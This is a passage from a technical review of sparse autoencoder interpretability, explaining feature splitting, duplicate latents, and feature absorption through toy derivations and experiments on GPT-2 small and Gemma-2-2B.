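Splitting also makes the number of latents a poor estimate of the number of features. The narrower dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had one and two San Francisco latents, while the wider one had eleven, so the count depends on the dictionary's width.

The number of latents can grow quickly when a dictionary has a separate one for each combination of features. A model that distinguishes 50 common words in 40 kinds of text could be described with 90 latents, one for each word and one for each kind of text. A dictionary with a latent for every combination would need 2,000. Bricken and colleagues suggest that we may be able to understand such latents as a family with two parameters, the word and the context, which would make them much easier to analyse.

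Braun and colleagues compared an ordinary SAE with an output-trained one in layer 6, choosing a pair that degraded the model's predictions by similar amounts. The ordinary SAE had about 26,000 live latents and the output-trained one about 15,000. The ordinary SAE's decoder directions were also slightly closer to their nearest neighbours, by 0.04 in average cosine similarity, which suggests more splitting. But the output-trained SAE could also use fewer latents by ignoring variation that doesn't affect the output, so splitting may not explain the whole difference of about 11,000 latents.

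Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, argue that a flat list of latents has limited value because related ideas are scattered over many latents and the list doesn't show how they are related. They therefore select the latents relevant to one field and link them in graphs. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers publish a dictionary's duplication rate alongside its reconstruction error, so that users at least know not to treat the dictionary's width as a count of distinct features.

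### Grouping latents in circuit graphs

The extra work from feature splitting is easiest to see in circuit tracing, which tries to show step by step how a model reaches an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) introduced a widely used version that replaces part of each layer with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE whose latents read from one layer and can write to all later ones. The method then produces an attribution graph for a given prompt. The graph's nodes include the active latents, and its edges show how strongly one node influences another.

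Barez and colleagues point out that a latent that can write to several layers doesn't have to be encoded again in each. This removes one source of duplication, but related latents still appear side by side in the graphs, so researchers combine nodes with similar roles into "supernodes". For example, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* groups latents related to Texas.

Splitting can hide a strong connection if the copies aren't grouped. Suppose "Texas" has five copies and "the next word is Austin" has four. The connection between the two concepts becomes 20 edges, each with 5 per cent of the original strength. A rule that dropped every edge below 10 per cent would delete the entire connection. Adding up the edges between the two groups recovers it.

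According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), grouping the latents in one prompt's graph by hand can take an experienced researcher about two hours. The paper automates this by recording where each latent is most active on additional prompts, then combining latents with the same role and name, such as "Texas", into a supernode. To check the groups, it suppresses one entity's latents and amplifies another's, then compares the results with those of interventions on equally influential latents chosen without regard to meaning.

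*ADAG* (2026) groups latents by what influences them and by what they influence. Two latents count as similar only if they match on both, which helps separate latents with opposite effects on the output. The comparison uses only contexts in which both latents occur, so it works better for duplicate latents than for latents that divide a feature's contexts between them.

A simpler method is to give a language model short descriptions of the latents and ask it to group them. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) tested this on questions with an unstated middle step, such as finding the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model produced a group for the middle step (Texas in this example) in 97 of 100 prompts, and its groups were as interpretable as groups made by humans.

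This is strong evidence that grouping no longer has to be manual, at least for simple questions. But *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* groups latents by their descriptions alone, ignoring which layer and word each belongs to and how they influence one another. It can therefore group latents that have similar descriptions but different functions. Even if a group is interpretable, its members may not be interchangeable.

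### When finer latents are harmless or useful

Bricken and colleagues view splitting favourably. They conjecture that the model has clusters of very similar features, and that a narrow dictionary returns one latent for each cluster while a wide one separates the members. If so, choosing exactly the right width matters less than it seems, because a narrow dictionary gives a summary of the model and a researcher can turn to a wider one for detail. In the base64 investigation, for example, one general latent led to three specific ones.

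Narrow latents can also explain a broad latent that seems puzzling. In one small dictionary, some latents fired on every instance of a single token, such as the "P" at the start of a word. These seemed pointless, because the model can learn what usually follows a token without using this layer. Wider dictionaries had many latents for "P" in different contexts, each with different effects on the next token, which the single latent had averaged together.

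Finer latents can stay readable too. Braun and colleagues had a language model describe about 200 latents from each SAE and scored how well the descriptions predicted the latents' activations. Ordinary and output-trained SAEs that used similar numbers of latents per token had no detectable difference in average score, although the ordinary SAEs showed more signs of splitting. This is indirect evidence that splitting doesn't harm readability, because the SAEs also differed in other ways.

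Latents that are easy to interpret aren't enough for every use. The case for feature splitting is strongest when each narrower latent follows a distinction that changes the model's predictions, such as the distinction between "the" in algebra and "the" in machine learning. The narrow algebra latent is more useful than a general "the" latent to someone who wants to know what the model predicts after "the" in an algebra textbook.

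For questions about a whole concept, splitting is harmless only if researchers can find all the parts and treat them as a group. They can then remove the parts together, raise an alarm when any of them fires, and add up their edges in a graph. Nobody has found a useful distinction among the ten position latents in GPT-2 small, but even these would do little harm to someone who had the complete list. Researchers could recognise them as parts of one attribute because that task had labels, which most concepts in a language model lack.

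## Why sparsity penalties favour splitting and permit copies

An SAE's training loss favours accurate reconstruction from few or weak activations. No term in it favours using one latent per feature, and a dictionary can often reach a lower loss by splitting a feature than by keeping it whole. An SAE may therefore split features even if the language model stores each one along a single direction. By contrast, the L1 penalty neither favours nor discourages exact copies.

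### The saving from merging two features

The word "short" has a general feature, "starts with S", and a specific one, "short". Suppose their directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors and both features have strength 1. The activation vector is then $w_1 + w_2$.

Two separate latents reconstruct this vector with an activation of 1 each, so the L1 penalty applies to a total of 2. A single latent pointing along $(w_1 + w_2)/\sqrt{2}$ reconstructs it equally well with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.414), the length of the vector. Merging the latents therefore reduces total activation by 29 per cent and the number of active latents from two to one.

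For features of strength $a$ and $b$, the total is $a + b$ with separate latents and $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$ with a merged one. Merging always lowers the total when both features are present, but only slightly if one of them is weak. With strengths of 1 and 0.1, the total falls from 1.1 to 1.005. A TopK SAE is constrained instead by the number of active latents, which still falls from two to one and frees a slot for another feature. *C²R* makes this argument for both L1 and TopK, and proposes a penalty meant to reverse the preference for merging.

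The L1 penalty also shrinks activations, but the merged latent is still the better option. With the best activations, the loss is $2\lambda - \lambda^2/2$ for separate latents and $1.414\lambda - \lambda^2/4$ for the merged one. The merged loss is lower for every $\lambda$ at which the separate latents would be active.

### From merging to absorption

The merged latent can't do the whole job, because "sand" also starts with S. Chanin and colleagues therefore analyse a family of two-latent SAEs that runs from no absorption to full absorption as a parameter $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1:

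| | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| General latent | $w_1 - \delta w_2$ | $w_1$ |
| Specific latent | $w_2$ | $w_2 + \delta w_1$ |

On "sand", the general latent has an activation of 1 and the specific latent is silent. On "short", the activations are $1 - \delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,w_1 + (w_2 + \delta w_1) = w_1 + w_2.$$

The reconstruction is therefore perfect for every $\delta$. Let $p_{11}$ be the probability that both features occur and $p_{10}$ the probability that only the general one does. The average total activation is then

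$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10},$$

which falls steadily as $\delta$ increases.

This formula overstates the reduction in the penalty, because the specific latent's decoder direction has length $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. SAEs usually keep every direction at length one, since they could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by using longer directions and smaller activations. With the direction rescaled, the total on "short" is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. Absorption still lowers this total, from 2 without absorption to 1.618 at $\delta = 0.5$ and 1.414 with full absorption. In the toy data of Chanin and colleagues, the general feature occurs in 25 per cent of inputs and the specific one in 5 per cent. Full absorption lowers the average total from 0.30 to 0.271, whereas the original formula gives 0.25.

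Shi and colleagues point out that the proof covers only this family, with perpendicular features and no offsets, and doesn't establish the global minimum. A dictionary outside the family could have an even lower loss. The proof also doesn't show that training reaches full absorption, although SAEs do move towards it in the toy experiments.

Two of those experiments relax the assumptions. In one, the strength of the general feature varied. The merged direction fixes the ratio between the two features, so the general latent supplies any shortfall in the general feature. When both features had strength 1, the general latent fired at only 0.22, and when the general feature fell to 0.75, it stopped firing. In the other experiment, the specific feature appeared without the general one in 5 per cent of its occurrences. The general latent then fired at 0.67 when both were present. Chanin and colleagues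 call these cases partial absorption.

They also found absorption with BatchTopK, which has no L1 penalty. The data had 12 features, and the SAE could use two latents per input on average. The stated probabilities imply an average of 2.14 features per input, slightly too many for each to have its own latent. With full absorption, the general and specific features together never need more than one latent, which lowers the average number of latents needed to 1.9.

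### Why splitting waits for spare latents

When the four toy features were independent, an SAE with four latents gave each feature its own latent, even though merging two features saves activation whenever they occur together. Two independent features, A and B, produce three kinds of non-empty input: A alone, B alone and both together. A latent for the combination can't replace the latent for A or the one for B, so merging would require a third latent.

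That third latent could instead represent a new feature, C. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and all strengths equal to 1, a latent for C lowers the loss by 0.90 each time C occurs, because it removes nearly all of the reconstruction error. A latent for "A and B" lowers the loss by 0.056 each time they occur together, because it only reduces the penalty. Using the latent for "A and B" would therefore lower the total loss more only if the combination were at least about 16 times as common as C.

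Michaud and colleagues model the same competition for latents, but with curved features instead of combinations. This competition helps explain why splitting increases with dictionary width. In a narrow dictionary, an extra latent reduces the loss more if it represents a missing feature. A wide dictionary already covers the common features, so giving the latent to a common combination can reduce the loss more than giving it to one of the remaining features.

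In a strict hierarchy, by contrast, the specific feature never occurs without the general one. There are only two kinds of non-empty input, so two latents are enough to give each kind its own. Absorption can therefore appear even when the dictionary has exactly as many latents as features.

### Copies and partitions along one direction

The saving from merging depends on the two features having different directions. Suppose instead that a single feature with direction $d$ has strength $a$, and that $m$ latents with that same direction supply shares $s_1, \dots, s_m$ of it, which add up to 1. Their combined contribution is

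$$\sum_i s_i\, a\, d = a\,d,$$

and their total activation is $\sum_i s_i\, a = a$. Both are the same as for a single latent, however many copies there are and however they divide the feature. A partition gives the same result more directly, since only one latent is active on each input and it has the activation $a$.

| Arrangement | Total activation | Active latents on one input |
|---|---|---|
| One latent | $a$ | 1 |
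| $m$ copies that fire together | $a$ | $m$ |
| Partition into $m$ latents | $a$ | 1 |

The L1 penalty is therefore the same for all three. TopK discourages copies that fire together, because each one takes up a slot. If an SAE can use 32 latents per input, a feature with four copies leaves 28 for everything else, instead of 31. JumpReLU's penalty counts active latents, so it discourages such copies too. But neither method penalises a partition, which activates only one latent on any given input. The only drawback of a partition is that its extra latents can't represent other features.

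*C²R* goes too far in saying that L1 and TopK "strictly favor" splitting. For L1, its proof compares $\alpha z_1 + z_2$ with $\sqrt{(\alpha z_1)^2 + z_2^2}$, where $z_1$ is the strength of the feature, $\alpha$ is the share of it that moves to a second latent, and $z_2$ is the strength of that latent's own component. The first expression is larger only if $z_2$ isn't zero. For a pure copy, $z_2 = 0$, so the two are equal. The TopK argument, in which two active latents are reduced to one, also requires a second component.

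*Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) claims, by contrast, that L1 suppresses a redundant copy because the copy adds to the penalty without improving the reconstruction. This is true if one latent supplies the whole feature and a copy fires on top of it. But if each latent supplies half, neither is redundant, so L1 does not suppress either. The claim also holds for latents that carry the same information along perpendicular directions, where merging them lowers the total activation by 29 per cent, as it does for "short".

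L1 is on the boundary between penalties that are lower when one latent represents a feature and penalties that are lower when several do. If the penalty were the sum of the square roots of the activations, a feature of strength 1 would have a penalty of 1 with one latent and 1.41 when split equally between two copies. If it were the sum of the squares, the penalties would be 1 and 0.5.

The L1 loss favours neither one latent nor several copies, so whether copies appear must depend on something else in training. The ten-unit experiment described earlier ended without copies, but Dorrell doesn't know why, and a larger dictionary trained differently might end up with them.

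### How a copy can become a split

Copies are less stable if the feature has more than one dimension. Suppose the activation vectors lie on a unit circle, and the dictionary has latents along the horizontal and vertical axes plus a spare copy of the horizontal one. Reconstructing a point at 45 degrees takes a total activation of 1.41, with or without the copy. If the copy rotates by 10 degrees towards the vertical, the rotated copy and the vertical latent can reconstruct the same point with a total of 1.30. The original horizontal latent is still available for points that gain nothing from the rotation.

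Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version for features that fill a subspace evenly in every direction. A set of perpendicular latents that spans the subspace can already represent every input, but adding a latent that points between them still lowers the L1 loss when the penalty isn't too large. A dictionary padded with copies is not a local minimum, because turning a copy slightly can lower the loss. The exact indifference holds only for a feature with a single direction, since L1 favours separating spare copies once the data vary in a second direction.

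The proof assumes the best possible activations for each input and applies only to L1. For SAEs that limit the number of active latents, Dalili and Mahdavi have a separate geometric result. Suppose a feature needs $D$ dimensions, its vectors have length $t$, and at most $k$ latents can be active for it. If $k$ is smaller than $D$, the number of latents needed to keep every reconstruction error below $\varepsilon$ is at least proportional to

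$$\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(D-k)/k}.$$

With one active latent, halving the error doubles this bound for a two-dimensional feature and quadruples it for a three-dimensional one. But once $k$ reaches $D$, $D$ latents are enough for perfect reconstruction. An SAE with dozens of active latents could use two for a circle, so the bound forces splitting only if other features take up all but one of them. The bound gives the number of latents a given accuracy requires, whereas the L1 result shows that extra latents lower the loss even when they aren't needed.

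### Why "labrador" can't coexist with "dog"

Chanin and colleagues use their family to show that one particular change lowers the loss. Dorrell instead asks what must be true of any dictionary whose loss no small change can lower. This analysis is idealised, since it leaves out the encoder and gives each input the non-negative activations that minimise the L1 loss.

Let $z_j(x)$ be the activation of latent $j$ on input $x$, $\mathbb{E}[z_j]$ its average over the dataset, and $\theta_{dj}$ the angle between the decoder directions of latents $d$ and $j$. An optimal dictionary must satisfy the following for every latent $d$:

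$$\big(1 - \cos\theta_{dj}\big)_{j \neq d} \;\in\; \text{conv}\left\{\left(\frac{z_j(x)}{\mathbb{E}[z_j]}\right)_{j \neq d} : z_d(x) = 0\right\}.$$

The left-hand side lists how far each of the other latents' directions is from $d$'s. The right-hand side is the convex hull (Conv) of the other latents' activations on inputs where $d$ is inactive, with each activation divided by that latent's average. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of these points. The condition requires the other latents to vary enough while $d$ is inactive to match the angles between the directions.

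The condition is simpler for a pair of latents that are sometimes both silent:

$$1 - \cos\theta_{dj} \;\le\; \max_{x:\, z_d(x) = 0} \frac{z_j(x)}{\mathbb{E}[z_j]}.$$

If the directions are perpendicular, the left-hand side is 1, so latent $j$ must reach at least its overall average on some input where $d$ is inactive.

Now let $d$ be a latent for "dog" and $j$ a latent for "labrador". Every labrador is a dog, so $j$ never fires without $d$, and the right-hand side is zero. The condition can then hold only if $\cos\theta_{dj} = 1$, so the two latents would have the same direction. A dictionary with separate directions for "dog" and "labrador" that both fire on labradors is therefore never optimal.

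Suppose we tilt the "labrador" direction towards "dog" by an amount $\delta$, and reduce the "dog" activation by $\delta$ whenever "labrador" fires. The reconstruction stays the same. The longer "labrador" contribution adds only about $\delta^2/2$ of activation, which is less than the $\delta$ removed from "dog" when the tilt is small, so a small enough tilt always lowers the loss. This is the first step along the family described by Chanin and colleagues.

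The change works because "dog" is always active when "labrador" is, so there is always some "dog" activation to remove. If "labrador" were also active on inputs without a dog, the tilted direction would add an unwanted "dog" component to those inputs, and "dog" would need a negative activation to cancel it.

Splitting solves the problem by replacing "dog" with a latent for each breed. Each breed latent fires only when the others are inactive, so the condition is easy to satisfy. Dorrell shows that it always holds for mutually exclusive latents with perpendicular directions if some inputs activate none of them. If the breed latents' directions share a "dog" component, the condition is even easier to satisfy because its left-hand side is smaller.

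Absorption solves the problem by keeping the "dog" latent but stopping it from firing on labradors. This again gives two mutually exclusive latents, "labrador" and "dog other than a labrador". Dorrell therefore describes absorption as splitting in which one part is a leftover category. The gaps in a general latent can look arbitrary because they fall wherever a more specific latent happens to exist.

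A related condition covers features that the dictionary leaves out. If a dictionary has a "dog" latent but none for "labrador", it can lower the loss by adding some of the labrador component to the "dog" direction, even if the two are perpendicular, instead of leaving that component entirely in the reconstruction error. This is hedging, derived by a different argument. A hierarchy therefore causes problems whether or not the dictionary has room for the specific feature.

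### Testing the condition on GPT-2 small

Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on an SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 activations of GPT-2 small from web text. On 65,024 tokens of similar text, about 3,700 latents were active on more than 0.5 per cent of tokens, which gives 14 million ordered pairs. Lowering the cut-off to 0.2 per cent raised the number of pairs to 77 million. No pair violated the condition at either cut-off. Dorrell also tested sets of up to 100 latents against each of the 25 latents closest to failing, and found none that violated the joint condition.

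This agrees with the theory, but the test is easy to pass. A latent that is active on 0.5 per cent of tokens has an average activation across all tokens of about one two-hundredth of its usual strength when active. When the two latents have perpendicular directions, it passes by reaching that average just once while the other is inactive. The test therefore detects only nearly perfect hierarchies.

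Passing also doesn't rule out absorption, since a dictionary that has absorbed all its hierarchies would pass, as would one whose features were never nested. The result does show that this SAE has no strict parent-and-child pairs among its commonly active latents.

To check that the condition can fail at all, Dorrell applied the same SAE to activations for which it wasn't trained:

| GPT-2 layer | Violating pairs | Share of variance left unexplained |
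|---|---|---|
| 4 | 146 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 22 | 0.47 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 8 (training layer) | 0 | 0.14 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 3 | 1.38 |

There are more violations in the earlier layers, but the trend is weaker than it looks from the counts. At layer 6, 18 of the 22 pairs involve the same general latent. It fires on every token near the start of a text, so every latent that fires only there counts as its "child". At layer 8, it fires on only 6 to 38 per cent of those tokens. At layer 10, the SAE reconstructs the activations worse than a constant would, so the three violations there are weak evidence.

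Other kinds of text gave similar results. English Wikipedia produced no violating pairs, while French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. One of the general latents responds to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". On French text it is active so often that latents for English grammar fire only when it does. In Python code, a latent for stray spaces in prose became the "parent" of a latent for islands and beaches. These hierarchies are absent from the SAE's training data and appear because one latent becomes active almost everywhere on unfamiliar text.

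A violation is therefore better evidence that an SAE doesn't suit the data than that the language model has a hierarchy of concepts. Dorrell suggests using the condition as a quick check of whether an SAE suits the data. But the SAE also fits layers 7 and 9 worse than layer 8, and neither layer has violations, so the check would miss moderate mismatches.

### One latent for every ray

The same reasoning predicts how far splitting can go. If two latents with different directions are active on an input, a single latent pointing from the decoder's offset towards the activation vector could reconstruct that input equally well with less total activation. With an unlimited number of latents, the best dictionary therefore never needs more than one active latent per input. Inputs on the same ray from the offset can share a latent because they differ only in strength.

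When the penalty is small, the best offset is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on two-dimensional data in the shape of a cross. The learned offset was in the middle of the cross, and only four latents were active, one for each arm. One-dimensional data can extend from the offset in at most two directions, so a quantity that varies in both needs at most two opposing latents.

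The ray result also completes the argument about "short". If "starts with S" and "short" are the only features, and most inputs have neither, the offset stays at or very near zero for a small penalty. The remaining inputs lie on two rays, one through $w_1$ and one through $w_1 + w_2$. The two latents that cover these rays exactly are those of full absorption, so absorption is the global optimum of the idealised loss in this simple case.

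Real activation vectors hardly ever lie on exactly the same ray. For the 8 billion vectors that Bricken and colleagues collected from their one-layer model, the ideal dictionary could therefore need almost 8 billion latents. Each would describe a single token in a single text, and the dictionary would not capture what the tokens have in common. Dorrell's proof relies on the loss having no misleading local minima, which is guaranteed once the dictionary has $N(N+1)/2$ latents for $N$ inputs, or about 500,000 for 1,000 inputs. Nobody would train such a dictionary, but the result shows that the loss favours more specific latents as dictionaries get wider. A wider dictionary is not guaranteed to settle on a fixed set of features.

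The penalty strength determines when this process stops. With the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ used so far (Dorrell's coefficient is half as large), a new latent can lower the loss as long as some input has a reconstruction error vector longer than $\lambda/2$. Inputs within $\lambda/2$ of the offset don't activate any latent, so a stronger penalty leaves more of the data unencoded and reduces the number of rays that need a latent.

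For the inputs that do activate a latent, the rule is very strict. Shrinkage alone leaves an error of $\lambda/2$ along the direction of every active latent, so any error in another direction takes the total above the threshold. For a circle with $n$ evenly spaced latents, the largest error is

$$\frac{\lambda/2}{\cos(180^\circ/n)}.$$

This is 41 per cent above the threshold with four latents, 8 per cent with eight and 0.9 per cent with 24. Adding another latent would always help, but by less each time. In a real dictionary, competition from other features would probably stop the splitting long before the rule does.

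### What the idealised analysis leaves out

Dorrell's conditions are necessary for an optimum but not sufficient, so a dictionary can satisfy them and still have a higher loss than another. They apply to the L1 loss and don't necessarily hold for TopK or JumpReLU.

The larger difference between the idealised problem and a real SAE is that the idealised problem has no encoder. It gives each input the best activations for that input, whereas an SAE has to compute the activations for every input with the same matrix multiplication and a ReLU. The two are equivalent if all decoder directions are perpendicular, which is possible only if there are no more latents than the layer has dimensions. They can also agree if no two directions have a positive cosine, which allows at most twice as many latents as dimensions. The SAE for GPT-2 small has 32 times as many, so it cannot meet either condition.

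The encoder can make splitting less useful than the ideal analysis predicts. Changing a vector's length doesn't change its ray, so an ideal dictionary would have kept splitting the synthetic spheres of Michaud and colleagues even when the lengths varied. Their trained SAEs stopped benefiting from splitting much sooner, probably because the ReLU encoder has a fixed threshold.

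## Feature absorption: general units with unexplained gaps

If SAE losses favour absorption, real dictionaries should contain general latents that fail to activate on some of the cases they should cover. Checking this requires knowing when a latent should activate, and for most concepts nobody has a complete list of cases. Chanin and colleagues therefore used the first letter of a token, which is known for every token in the vocabulary. Most earlier studies had looked only at the inputs that activate a latent most strongly, which can't reveal the cases it misses.

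### First letters as a test case

The main experiments used Gemma-2-2B and Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs from Google DeepMind. Chanin and colleagues tested all the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents for the residual stream, the running total that each layer of the model reads and adds to. Each prompt contains a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ends with an unsolved one, such as "dog has the first letter:". They took the activation vector from the position of the word in the unsolved example, here "dog".

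As a reference, they trained a linear probe for each letter, which is a logistic regression that predicts whether the token starts with that letter from a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation vector. The probe's weights define a direction. The overlap between the S probe's direction and a latent's decoder direction shows how much of "starts with S" the latent adds.

They then picked the latent whose encoder direction was closest to each probe and measured its precision and recall. Precision $P$ is the share of the latent's firings that are on tokens with the letter, and recall $R$ is the share of tokens with the letter on which it fires. The F1 score combines them:

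$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

No SAE matched the probes. With few active latents per token (a low $L_0$), the letter latents had high precision and low recall, and with many they had low precision and high recall. Average F1 was highest at an $L_0$ of 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12 and 50 to 100 in later layers. But rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest $L_0$, so no single setting was best for every letter.

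### Separating splits from gaps

Low recall alone doesn't show absorption, because an ordinary split also causes it. If one latent covers "l" and another covers "L", each misses what the other catches. To detect such splits, Chanin and colleagues used k-sparse probing, which measures how well a few latents predict the letter together:

1. Train a logistic regression on all the latents, with an L1 penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero.
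2. Keep the $k$ latents with the largest weights.
3. Train a new logistic regression on those $k$ latents alone and measure its F1.
4. Repeat for each $k$ from 1 to 15.

An extra latent counts as part of a split if going from $k$ to $k+1$ latents raises F1 by more than 0.03. In one layer 0 dictionary, adding a second latent raised F1 for L by about 0.08, and each later one added less than 0.01. The first two latents were the lowercase and capital latents described earlier. For N, no extra latent added as much as 0.01. Chanin and colleagues report that any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 works well.

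The threshold also sets a minimum size for a split. Suppose the main latents have perfect precision and a recall of 0.90, and another latent would recover 2 per cent more of the cases. F1 would rise only from 0.947 to 0.958, which is too little for that latent to count as a split. A small subtype can therefore register as absorption but not as a split, even if its latent has a clear meaning.

### The missing word "short"

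In a layer 3 dictionary with 16,000 latents and an $L_0$ of 59, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although the probe classifies that token correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085 fires instead, both on "short" and on variants such as "SHORT".

The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the general latent's cosine. But latent 1085's activation is about five times as large, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S". Someone searching for latents that closely resemble the probe could easily overlook it.

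Chanin and colleagues ran two ablations to test whether the model uses this component. They scored the output by the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other 25. Setting latent 1085 to zero on "short" lowered the score by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. When they removed the probe direction from latent 1085 and ablated what was left, the score did not change significantly. The latent's effect on spelling therefore comes from its small "starts with S" component.

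### The absorption rate

Chanin and colleagues turned this case study into an automatic count. For each letter, they took the main latents found by k-sparse probing and collected the tokens on which all of them were silent but the probe was right. They then estimated every latent's ablation effect with integrated gradients, a faster method that adds up the output's sensitivity along a path from a baseline to the actual activation. A token counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and leads the next latent by at least 1.0. The rate is

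$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed tokens}}{\text{tokens with the letter that the probe classifies correctly}}.$$

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Absorption rates were higher in wider and sparser SAEs, varied widely between letters, and showed no obvious pattern across layers. They also found absorption in both L1 and TopK SAEs that they trained for two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

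The count can detect absorption only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By about layer 18, the model has copied the letter to the position where it gives its answer, so ablating latents at the word's own position no longer changes the output. Absorption may well continue in later layers.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* reports results for the same model from a TopK dictionary with about 4,000 latents and an $L_0$ of 40. The latent for S had a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.77, and it missed 682 test tokens. Other latents absorbed 486 of these, or about 16 per cent of all S tokens in the test, and one of them absorbed 306.

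### Partial absorption

The original measure is conservative, because it requires the main latents to be completely silent and a single other latent to dominate. It therefore misses partial absorption, as in the toy experiment where the general latent fired at only 0.22 with both features at strength 1. On those inputs, the specific latent fired at 1.27. Since its decoder direction has length one, it must have supplied about

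$$\sqrt{1.27^2 - 1^2} \approx 0.78$$

of the general feature along with the specific one. The general latent supplied the missing 0.22.

When the general feature had a strength of 0.90, the general latent fired at only 0.12. Someone who took that activation at face value would conclude that the general feature was barely present.

In the other toy experiment, where the specific feature sometimes occurred alone, the specific latent supplied only about 0.3 of the general feature. The latent adds this component even when the general feature is absent, so a larger share would have caused a larger error on those inputs.

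*SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of tests for SAEs, revised the measure to include partial absorption and absorption by several latents together. Manual inspection had turned up cases that the original missed. One way to make this change, which Chanin and colleagues describe, is to replace the ablation with the share of the probe direction that each latent supplies:

$$\frac{f_i(x)\; d_i \cdot p}{x \cdot p},$$

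where $p$ is the probe direction. This is faster and works at every layer, but it no longer shows that the model uses the information.

Dalili and Mahdavi used such shares to measure absorption in GPT-2, with three training runs for each kind of SAE. Their "full" rate counts cases in which the main latents are silent and one other latent supplies at least 40 per cent of the probe direction. Their "mean" rate averages the share that up to three other latents supply, and also covers main latents that fire too weakly. Besides first letters, they tested ten families of concepts with 4 to 16 members each, using a probe for membership of each family. The rates for dictionaries of 24,576 latents, in per cent, were:

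| Concepts and SAE | Mean rate at $L_0$ = 60 / 120 / 240 | Full rate at $L_0$ = 60 / 120 / 240 |
|---|---|---|
| First letters, TopK | 12 / 22 / 23 | 22 / 23 / 18 |
| First letters, BatchTopK | 9 / 25 / 32 | 15 / 21 / 28 |
| Families, TopK | 49 / 53 / 54 | 27 / 25 / 21 |
| Families, BatchTopK | 49 / 55 / 66 | 30 / 30 / 27 |

The mean rate can be lower than the full rate because it excludes latents whose cosine with the probe is below 0.1, whereas the full rate includes latents with cosines as low as 0.025. In a published SAE for the larger model Mistral-7B, the mean first-letter rate was 66 per cent and the full rate was 17 per cent.

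The family results are the best evidence that absorption isn't limited to spelling, but the exact rates are uncertain. They varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points for the TopK full rate at an $L_0$ of 120. Some of the apparent absorption may also be ordinary splitting, since a latent for an uncommon family member can be too small to pass the 0.03 threshold.

The first-letter results don't follow the trends from Gemma Scope. With BatchTopK, both rates rose as the dictionary became less sparse. At an $L_0$ of 60, doubling the width from 12,288 left TopK's mean rate at 11 to 12 per cent and halved BatchTopK's from 18.5 to 9.1 per cent. More active latents could raise the mean rate simply by spreading the probe direction over more of them, but that wouldn't explain the rise in the full rate.

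For Gemma-2-2B, however, *A Geometric View* supports the original trend for sparsity. As $L_0$ increased, the probability that the general latent fired when the specific one did rose from 0.41 to 0.91 and then to 0.99, but at the highest $L_0$ values the latents were becoming polysemantic. The effect of sparsity on absorption may therefore depend on the model, the type of SAE and the scoring rule.

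### Why a gap is worse than a clean split

After a clean split, such as the one between lowercase and capital L, someone can name the parts and combine them. An absorbed latent is more misleading because it looks reliable. Its strongest examples all start with S, and the description "starts with S" doesn't show that "short" is an exception. *SAEBench* gives the example of a latent that fires on 95 per cent of S tokens and fails on an arbitrary 5 per cent. The tokens it misses depend on the other latents in the dictionary, so a list of exceptions for one SAE may be wrong for another.

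Combining latents also works less well than it does for a clean split. In a TopK dictionary with 65,000 latents, *A Geometric View* found about 79 absorbing latents per letter. Many stood for a word and its translations, such as "love", "Liebe" and "amor". About half of the tokens that absorbing latents fired on didn't start with the relevant letter. The latent that absorbed 306 S tokens fires on "st" anywhere, including in "isStatic" and "RestController", and only 56 per cent of its tokens start with S. A detector that combined all these latents would catch more S words but would also fire on many others.

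Gaps may also make a model harder to edit. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter that Gemma-2-2B predicted by setting the true letter's latent to zero and raising another letter's latent to its usual level. The best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9, produced a substantial change on average, but the prediction changed completely for some tokens and not at all for others. Absorption could explain this, since setting an inactive latent to zero has no effect. The averages don't show whether absorption had occurred on the unaffected tokens.

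The probe reveals the gaps in latents that track first letters. Chanin and colleagues worry about safety applications, such as a latent intended to track deceptive behaviour. Nobody has a complete set of labels for deception, so similar gaps in such a latent could go unnoticed.

### Whether the model has the same categories

Comparing latents with a probe assumes that the human category is also a feature of the model. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, points out that "is letter L" might be two features in the model, one for uppercase and one for lowercase. An SAE with a latent for each would then describe the model correctly. The k-sparse probe allows for this example, but not for a category that the model divides into many small features.

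*A Geometric View* re-examined 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and found that only about 5 per cent of the letter latents closely matched the human category "starts with this letter". Most were broader and meant roughly "this letter near the start", so the latent for B also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". This mismatch explains false positives better than it explains absorption, because the S latent did not fire on "Stasis" or "STOR", which start with S and so fit the broader meaning too.

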